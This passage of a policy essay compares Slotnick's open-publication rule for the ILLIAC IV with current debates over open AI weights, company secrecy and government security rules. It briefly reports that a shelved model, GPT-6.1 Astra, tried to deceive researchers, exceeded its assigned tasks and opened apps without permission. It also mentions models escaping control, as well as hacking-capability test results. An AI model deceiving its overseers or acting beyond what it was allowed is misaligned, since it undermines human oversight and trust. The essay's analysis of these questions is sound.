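Much of the research was public. NASA's engineers calculated airflow around wings and the Space Shuttle and compared many of the results with wind tunnel measurements. Hord also reprints a study that simulated galaxies in three dimensions. Two researchers from the University of Reading in England built a model of up to 10,000 interacting molecules, and its code was to be made available for general use. By 1978 the machine was running dozens of projects for federal agencies other than its two sponsors.

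Weather and climate work, which Slotnick had presented to the campus as a main civilian use of the ILLIAC IV, went badly. NASA researchers tried to move a global climate model onto the machine in the years before it was reliable. The program eventually ran to the end, but it produced negative atmospheric pressures, which are physically impossible.

Access to the computer narrowed after ARPA, its military sponsor, ended its support in June 1979. NASA reserved the machine for its own projects, cut the staff from about 115 to 85 and stopped accepting new work for other agencies. So the machine served the widest range of users between late 1976 and 1979, when the Defense Department was still paying for part of it and secret work no longer filled its time. Outsiders can lose access to a computer because of its owner's priorities and budget, even when nothing on it is classified.

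### What Illinois kept

Slotnick kept his military funding after he lost the machine. His group, by then called the Center for Advanced Computation, held an ARPA contract worth $4,000,646 from 12 July 1971 to 31 December 1974. The group's final report on that contract, *ILLIAC IV Applications Research* (1975), names Slotnick as principal investigator and is marked for unlimited public release.

The group wrote mathematical programs for the ILLIAC IV, tested them on a simulator in San Diego, and later ran several on the machine itself at Ames. It also worked with Purdue University on programs that classified land from satellite images for NASA and other civilian agencies. The report lists the project's publications and the advanced degrees that students earned through it. This was close to the open, ARPA-funded research that Slotnick had wanted on the campus.

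ARPA signed the contract six months after choosing Ames, so it was still willing to trust Slotnick's group with military research money. It objected to housing the machine at Illinois, but neither the protests nor the 1969 law stopped it from funding unclassified work there.

Slotnick does not seem to have seen the move as a defeat for openness. In 1976 he told Falk he was pleased that the project's overall objectives had, in substance, "come out well in the end", but he regretted the cost, the delay, the machine's limits and the small number of users. The regrets that Falk printed did not include secrecy, although the Fixed/Mobile Experiment, which Slotnick may not have known about, was occupying the computer at the time.

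### How other universities settled the conflict

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a larger problem of the same kind with its Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and also designed guidance for the Navy's nuclear missiles. After protests in 1969, MIT decided to give up the laboratory. In 1973 it became an independent non-profit, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, and continued its missile work. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which did classified defence research away from the main campus.

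In April 1969, students spent nine days occupying a Stanford laboratory that did classified work. The faculty moved to end such research on campus, and the trustees cut the university's ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a nearby contract research organisation with many military projects. Many of the protesters had instead asked Stanford to keep the institute and control it more closely, so that the university could stop the war research there. The institute became independent in 1970, and Stanford then had no say in what it did.

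Much of the University of Michigan's classified research took place at its Willow Run Laboratories, which specialised in radar and other forms of remote sensing. After several years of argument, the university separated from the laboratories, which became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan at the start of 1973. They too continued defence work.

These universities had to give up whole organisations and their staff, while Illinois gave up one machine and kept its researchers. The effect on secrecy was much the same. Each university removed secret work from its campus or reduced its responsibility for it, and the Defense Department could still have the work done elsewhere. Slotnick's refusal helped to keep the Illinois campus open, but the ILLIAC IV could still be used for secret work because ARPA controlled where it went and could choose an operator who accepted such work.

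## The case for publishing frontier AI research

Slotnick wanted everything computed on the ILLIAC IV at Illinois to become public. Most people who argue for openness in frontier AI ask only that developers be free to publish and that governments help those that do.

The Trump administration took this position in its July 2025 AI Action Plan (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It called open models "essential for academic research" and useful to businesses and governments that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It also wanted American open models to become standards abroad, but it left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". This support was unexpected, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US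 shared.

The administration has continued to favour open models, with some hesitation. In August 2026 it asked companies to submit their most capable closed models for voluntary testing before release. It exempted US companies' open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). That month the White House also listed 15 technologies critical to national security, but open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

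Companies made their case in an open letter on 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The letter initially had 25 signers, including Nvidia and Meta. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. The signers had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Google still keep their strongest models closed, so signing the letter evidently does not commit a company to publish anything.

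The arguments for openness do not all support publishing the same things. In a frontier AI project, the design is the model's architecture, and the programs are the code that trains and runs it. The results are test scores and research findings. The method is the training recipe, including the data, and the product is the model's weights.

### Repeating the work

Scientists find one another's mistakes by repeating the work, so they need to know how it was done. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes this argument most fully. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It argues that researchers need all of this to reproduce results, and that they should not have to rely "solely on a developer's assurances".

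Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well from memory. Developers can search the training data for exact copies and delete them, but reworded copies are harder to find. Ai2 published the training data and checkpoints for Olmo 3, and researchers at Arb Research and several universities used them to show that reworded copies can make progress look greater than it is. They could not have searched the training data if Ai2 had published only scores or only weights.

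Many open-weight releases do not meet this standard. The Decoder reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, with a technical report and some of its infrastructure code. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found that the launch post for the next model, K3.1 Pro, gave no information about changes to the architecture, the training data or the amount of computing used. People with the right hardware can run K3.1 Pro, but they could not repeat its training from that post.

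The argument from repetition therefore supports publishing results, methods, programs and designs. It gives less reason to publish weights, because a scientist who repeats a training run produces new ones. However, few groups outside the large companies could afford to repeat a frontier training run. For everyone else, published weights are a partial substitute that lets them rerun the tests.

Smaller models avoid this difficulty. Probabl, a software company that signed the letter, praises the teams behind TabICL and TabPFN, two models that make predictions from tables of data. Both teams published weights, code and detailed reports that other researchers can build on. But a model that predicts values in a spreadsheet has little use as a weapon, so its success as an open project is weak evidence for making frontier weights public.

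### Safety research outside the companies

A company may miss faults in its own model, or have commercial reasons not to look for them. The letter's signers argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a wide community of researchers can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards.

A model's weights let researchers look inside it. A researcher using a model through a company's website can send it a question and read the answer. With the weights, the researcher can also record the numbers inside the model as it produces the answer, alter some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used the weights, internal representations, and training data of Ai2's models to study demographic bias in medical applications.

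The administration conceded in its Action Plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended research on this problem under DARPA, which funded the ILLIAC IV when the agency was called ARPA. The recommendation does not require the results to be published.

This argument supports publishing weights and methods, but perhaps not the weights of the most capable models. Researchers can do much of their work on weaker open models if what they learn also holds for stronger closed ones. Otherwise, they need access to the models that could do the most harm if misused. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that researchers need "strong and transparent models", which suggests that weak ones will not always be enough. A company could partly meet this need by letting selected researchers examine a model privately.

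In a reply that Anthropic published three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and said he thought the opposite was at least as likely. A safeguard in an open model protects the public only if users leave it in place, and Hedlin (2026) warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that they can often remove it easily. Hedlin still wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin fears that the US will otherwise leave the field to China.

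### Secrecy and power

If only a few companies know how to build the most capable models, those companies can decide who uses the models and at what price. The letter's signers warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Ai2 similarly worries that universities and small laboratories, which cannot recreate everything themselves, would have to leave the direction of the field to large companies if they had no access to other people's models, data and code.

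For people who want to use AI, this is mainly an argument for publishing weights. A reader without a data centre can make little practical use of a paper on how to train a frontier model. Methods and programs matter more to possible competitors, who have the computers but not the knowledge.

Published weights spread power less widely than one might expect. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, which saves computation, but all of them have to be stored. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 17 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a medium-sized company could run the model. Most individuals would have to rent access to it, though they could choose among several suppliers. The developer can also attach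 legal conditions to the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

Amodei mainly fears a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the US has and uses them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights, since the most dangerous might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army and police. This limits the argument for publishing, because developers who publish cannot make others do the same, and a secretive government can read whatever they publish.

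### Attackers and defenders

The letter's signers argue that because people who attack computer systems already use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot adds that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

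With open weights, a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own computers and search its own code for flaws without showing that code to an AI company.

But defenders gain more than attackers only if they can find a flaw, write a fix and install it before someone exploits the flaw. This is often possible with software, because a supplier can send a fix to many machines at once, although owners of old systems may be slow to install it. Amodei expects biological attacks to be much harder to defend against. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. So the argument may justify releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws but not one that is as good at virology, and a general-purpose model may be good at both.

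Where the argument works, it supports publishing weights and results such as the details of a flaw once there is a fix. It gives little reason to publish how the developer trained the model.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

The letter's signers concede the main objection to their position, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers. Nobody can recall a published paper either, but its readers still have to build the model themselves.

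Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before it launched K3.1 Pro on its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. By Maier's account, Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

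It then tested that version against one without the cuts. For each task, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older K3 had solved 33.3%.

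The cuts helped only a little, removing 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points by which K3.1 Pro would otherwise have improved on K3, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloads the model still gets the rest. General coding skill probably explains much of what remained, and Moonshot could hardly remove that from a model it was promoting for coding.

Other people may also be able to restore what Moonshot removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, and K3's weights were already public. Someone with those weights, suitable security exercises and a great deal of computing power could try to produce something like the 90.5% version.

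K3 had looked less dangerous when it was released. In an evaluation that Forkast described, it failed all 41 tasks that required it to run its own code on a target, while most US models with strong hacking skills succeeded at about 20. It did complete a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The harm was limited mainly by K3's lack of skill, which further training can change. A developer therefore has to consider what other people could turn a model into, as well as what it can do at release.

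Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers already had. It says that it aims to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that closed models available for at least three months were better at hacking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. If attackers could already download a better tool, K3.1 Pro did not make them much more dangerous.

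That is a good defence of this one release, but a poor general rule. The comparison with closed models is weak because their owners can watch for misuse and cut off access. The standard also loosens whenever closed models improve, so it would eventually allow the release of weights with any level of hacking ability that a closed model had already reached. Moonshot may also have had other reasons for the cuts. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

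The letter's signers reply that closed models are not safe either, since outsiders can breach them. If thieves copy a closed model's weights, its owner cannot recall those copies any more than Moonshot can recall the weights it released. The risk of theft is a reason for closed companies to improve their security, but it does not make a deliberate release safer.

Amodei accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and he opposes a blanket ban on open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signers prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated when a test shows it is possible, the two positions are close. If people have to suffer the harm first, Amodei's approach is better for open weights, because by then the developer can no longer withdraw them.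 For the same reason, the White House's exemption for open models makes sense only while they are clearly less dangerous than the closed models it wants to test.

### Slotnick's rule in an AI laboratory

Taken literally, Slotnick's open-publication rule would require far more of an AI laboratory than the letter's signers ask for. How much more depends on whether he meant the rule to cover all processing or all research.

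Slotnick was thinking of a research computer and cannot have meant that a laboratory should publish the results of all its processing. That rule would cover model weights, which are numbers a computer calculates during training, including the weights from failed experiments and from models the laboratory had decided were too dangerous to release. Moonshot would break the rule by keeping the 90.5% version to itself. The laboratory would also have to publish its customers' private conversations, because answering their questions is processing too.

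If Slotnick meant all research, an AI laboratory could keep customers' conversations private but would have to report all its findings, including those that embarrassed it or helped its competitors. The rule would be less clear about a model's weights. An article on the airflow around a wing can include the calculated pressures, which are the result. An article about an AI model can describe what the model does, but readers cannot run the model from the description. Laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the article was enough or whether the trained model was itself the result.

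Slotnick probably meant the rule to show people at Illinois what the computer was doing and to keep secret work off it. A laboratory could achieve much of this by fully reporting how and why it trained a model and what the model can do, so it would probably not have to publish the weights. The reported versions of the rule set no deadline, so a laboratory whose model found a flaw in widely used software could wait for a fix before publishing the details.

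Ai2 comes closest to following the rule, because its fully open releases include the data, code and checkpoints as well as the weights. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter in favour of open weights, but either version of the rule would bar them from keeping their training methods secret.

The Action Plan's nearest equivalent to Slotnick's rule is a proposal to require federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets their AI models use, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. Slotnick's rule had no such exceptions in any reported version, and they would have weakened it badly, because ARPA could have called its recordings sensitive and kept them secret. In 1970 Slotnick took the government's money and tried to make it accept publication, whereas under the proposal the government would impose disclosure on the researchers it funds. The proposal would not require a company that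 trains a frontier model with its investors' money to disclose anything.

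## The case for letting AI companies decide what to withhold

Slotnick's rule made no exception for dangerous results, but many AI developers want one. They would publish by default and withhold what they themselves judge dangerous. To defend this position, they need a way to recognise dangerous results and must explain why outsiders should trust the judgement of a company that profits from keeping secrets.

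### How developers came to publish less

In 2017 the large AI companies were still fairly open. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. He expected more openness to do good in the short term, but worried about its effects once developers came close to building very advanced AI. If they all shared their code and ideas, they would be nearly level, and any developer that paused to make its system safer might lose the race. Each would then be tempted to skip safety measures that took time or made its system perform worse.

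Bostrom still thought developers should probably be open about their safety techniques and goals, so that outsiders could contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans.

OpenAI took a similar line in its 2018 charter. It was then publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

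In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that people might use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and studied possible harms with outside partners.

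OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused, but this is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one. The delay was also easy to get around. Before OpenAI released the full model, two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not much use for work so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

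A staged release also fails if someone steals what the developer planned to release next. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later, and says that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

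OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict text and then refined with human feedback. It omitted the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-2's weights but had published the size of each version. For GPT-4, it promised further technical details only to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

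### Comparing what attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes that researchers decide what to withhold by comparing how much publication would help people who want to misuse the work with how much it would help people trying to stop them.

To judge how much a paper would help attackers, the researcher first asks whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and then whether they could use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory, money and years of training. The most capable attackers may not need the paper and the least capable cannot apply it, so publication most helps those in between, who could use the idea but would not have come up with it themselves.

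Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to use it. To judge how much publication would help them, the researcher has to ask further how many people would start working on a defence as a result, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Keeping quiet gives limited protection, because software flaws are usually easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, and attackers may well find this one too. Publishing a working attack program would let people with very little skill exploit the flaw, so there is reason to leave the program out of the report. The report itself helps defenders a lot, since a browser has many hidden flaws and its maker may not know about this one. The maker can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely,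 and most users then receive it automatically. Under this test, the researcher should tell the maker first and the public later.

Suppose a biologist finds a method for making a dangerous virus. Few potential attackers could have worked it out themselves, so publishing it might give them an ability they would otherwise lack. They would still need equipment and laboratory skill, and the more they need, the weaker the case for secrecy. But the paper may not help defenders much. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even a good vaccine has to reach people one at a time. The test favours withholding the method, unless an effective treatment could follow within a reasonable time.

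People go wrong when they carry the habits of one field into another. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Publishing a flaw like this in software would have prompted a fix, but here the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

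Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research is often more like the lock example than the browser example, because AI can exploit the ordinary ways people deal with each other. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. Detecting the fakes helps only to a degree. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news so that it could be studied. When they filtered out the articles that their own detector caught, they found the remaining ones harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would make people less safe in a significant fraction of AI cases.

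Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work already gave most of it away. If every researcher reasoned like this, the field would publish everything, so they think each researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. They would therefore reject Moonshot's defence of K3.1 Pro, that attackers could already get models as good at hacking. This is probably too strict. It makes sense to ignore what a rival might publish next year, but withholding something attackers can already download protects nobody.

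The test covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the general benefits of science and the value of letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a result that fails the test may still be worth publishing. A developer could also publish part of a result, such as the idea behind a model, and withhold the weights. The idea mainly helps people who are almost skilled enough to have thought of it themselves, the code helps less skilled people, and the weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

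Even the browser example has become less clear since 2020. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws. Attackers can also move faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in one Anthropic experiment, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. If attackers have such a model and users take a week to install a fix, the announcement helps the attackers for most of that week. The test still gives a usable answer, but it depends on how fast each side works, which can change within months.

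### What companies withheld in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing papers, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Google's researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for GPT-4. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one DeepMind researcher told the newspaper (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

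Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to defenders first, beginning with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and the foundation behind Linux. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. This was a new kind of staged release, organised by group of users rather than by model size, as OpenAI had done when it released GPT-2 to everyone. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and wanted defenders to fix what they could before then.

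Later in June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and a small group of defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Companies also keep some models for their own use. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that did noticeably better than its predecessor on many internal tasks and that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Anthropic did not say in that explanation that Model 2 was too dangerous to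 sell. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* reported that a year earlier OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the leading school mathematics competition, and planned to keep it internal for months. An unreleased model may be dangerous, unfinished, or more useful to its owner than to customers.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After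 It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

The attacker and defender test was designed for cases where people misuse a technology that works, but GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe even for a customer with good intentions. OpenAI could also have withheld the model while publishing a full account of what went wrong. That account could help other developers find the same fault, and it would help an attacker much less than the model itself would.

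### Safety and commercial motives

The main objection to letting companies decide is that they often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same information, and outsiders cannot tell which was decisive. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, and readers cannot tell from its report which details it would have published without competitors. Acharya and Delaney, writing in AI Frontiers, point out that companies have a strong incentive to keep for themselves models that can do the work of engineers and researchers, since selling access would give competitors the same tools.

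A single safeguard can serve both commercial and safety purposes. Fable 5 passes some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to VKTR, a technology news site, it does the same with some requests related to distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Blocking distillation stops a rival from copying Anthropic's product cheaply. It may also stop someone from making a copy without the safeguards.

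Shevlane and Dafoe's test can expose some commercial secrecy. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A low score doesn't help an attacker, so safety can hardly be the reason for hiding it. But attackers could use a paper on how to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards until the developer found a remedy. The researchers said DeepMind had also blocked work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Outsiders who haven't seen those papers can't tell whether they described poor performance or something an attacker could exploit.

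The test works less well on training methods. If, as Bostrom argues, close competition makes developers careless, a leading company can say that keeping its methods secret preserves its lead and gives it time to be careful. Its safety reason for secrecy is then the same as its commercial reason, and the only good evidence of its motive would be how it used the time. If it released new models as fast as its rivals, it would have little claim to be acting for safety.

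Defenders of company discretion can reply that a decision may be right whatever the motive. The software developer Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he still expected Anthropic's caution about Mythos Preview to be warranted. Anthropic had better evidence for caution than OpenAI had with GPT-2. It could point to specific flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, had separately noticed that AI-written reports of security flaws were suddenly no longer worthless. This is a good reply when a company shows its evidence, but it doesn't help justify withholding a paper that nobody outside the company has seen.

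They can also reply that withholding a product costs money. OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely but still possible, since customers would soon abandon a model that deceived them and opened apps without permission. More importantly, this reply applies only to products. A company that withholds a training method usually loses little and keeps the method from its competitors.

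A company that withholds research may lose some researchers. Bostrom expected companies to publish partly because able researchers want to show what they can do. DeepMind's experience gives this limited support. The data company Zeki, cited in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks stricter publication rules may have contributed. However, departing staff also had offers of more money and of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the last year went to Anthropic, which is hardly open about its training methods and in 2025 hired 22 people for each one it lost. Many researchers evidently accept secrecy if the work and the pay are good enough.

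Commercial pressure can make a company too willing to release products. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message quoted by Fortune (2025) that nothing it said about AI safety was "carved in stone". In September 2026 Anthropic made its safeguards intervene less often, by 85 percent for medical and biological questions and by roughly 60 percent in cybersecurity for some users. Developers had complained about the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic called this an improvement, and it may have been one if the old safeguards had mostly stopped harmless questions, but outsiders can't easily tell a more accurate safeguard from a weaker one.

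Another reply is to give the decision to someone who does not profit from it. OpenAI (2025) says that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says that committee members may not consider shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. The campaign values this arrangement but writes that the committee only "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. A committee inside the company also addresses the conflict of interest better than it addresses the suspicion, since outsiders do not see what it considered.

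*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contains a stronger proposal, for a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. When the developer chooses, testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access next time. A board would remove that fear, but it would not decide which training methods the company should publish, and it would work only if companies agreed to it or a law required it.

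Slotnick did not have this conflict of interest, because he had no product to protect and the university had no customers to lose to competitors. His own interests favoured openness, since academics build their reputations by publishing and he needed to calm the campus. So nobody had reason to suspect him of using danger as an excuse for secrecy.

His rule also left much less to judgement, since it allowed only publishable work on the campus machine. An AI company that followed the same principle would not develop an ability it was unwilling to describe fully. Anthropic instead built Mythos Preview, limited who could use it and kept the training method secret. Under Slotnick's rule it would have had to publish the method, and other companies might then have built similar models before the defenders had finished their repairs.

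## The case for government security rules

An AI company that withholds a model still has to stop people from stealing it. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to chosen defenders only as long as nobody else copied the weights. People who want government security rules think companies cannot protect their most valuable work from foreign intelligence services, and that the state should either decide how to guard it or take it over.

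### Why companies may not be able to keep their secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he predicts that AI will soon be able to do AI research by itself. He argues that the first country to have such AI could improve its models very quickly and gain a decisive military advantage. He therefore thinks the leading companies' work deserves the same protection as the plans for a new bomber or submarine. In 2024, he wrote, it had about the same protection as an ordinary start-up's secrets.

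A spy could steal a model's weights or the methods used to train it. Stolen weights are useful immediately. Aschenbrenner worries most that China might steal a model that can do AI research and use it to catch up in a few months. Stolen methods take longer to use, but they help with every later model, and companies are inventing them now.

Better methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continues, a lead of $t$ months in methods is worth as much as multiplying one's computing power by

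$$2^{t/8}.$$

A two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having eight times as much computing power. Aschenbrenner guessed that US controls on chip exports made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers. At that rate, a Chinese developer who stole about 13 months' worth of methods would cancel that disadvantage.

Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why the government has to be involved. The first is that it can protect secrets better than companies can. Only a government can put employees through intensive vetting and threaten them with prison for leaking, and the National Security Agency knows far more than any company about how states attack. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought it would take more or less a government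 project to bring the chance below 10 percent. This estimate comes from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence.

The other, better reason is competition. If security measures slow research by 10 percent, a company that adopts them will fall behind its American rivals unless they have to adopt them too. This is a good argument for a common rule even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about how soon AI will automate research.

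He also argues that security makes AI development safer. Like Bostrom, he fears that close rivals would neglect safety, and he thinks a US lead of a year or two would leave enough time for safety work. A well-guarded computer system would also make it harder for a model that had escaped its developers' control to copy itself elsewhere.

Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of human-level AI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The case for security no longer depends on that forecast alone, because developers now plan for automated research. OpenAI, for example, expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

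### Guarding weights, restricting methods and taking over the work

A government could require AI companies to guard their model weights against theft, forbid researchers to publish their methods, or move frontier AI research into a government-run programme. These are different proposals, though people often discuss them as if they were one.

A company could lock up the weights of its best model and still publish a full account of how it trained the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting, so that the government and companies can adopt very high security if they later need it.

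Restricting methods would affect researchers much more, because it would limit what they could publish or say at conferences. Aschenbrenner believes restricting them is feasible, because he thinks that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough and that the company could vet and monitor them closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the research organisation RAND explain how a company could protect its methods but take no position on which ones it should protect.

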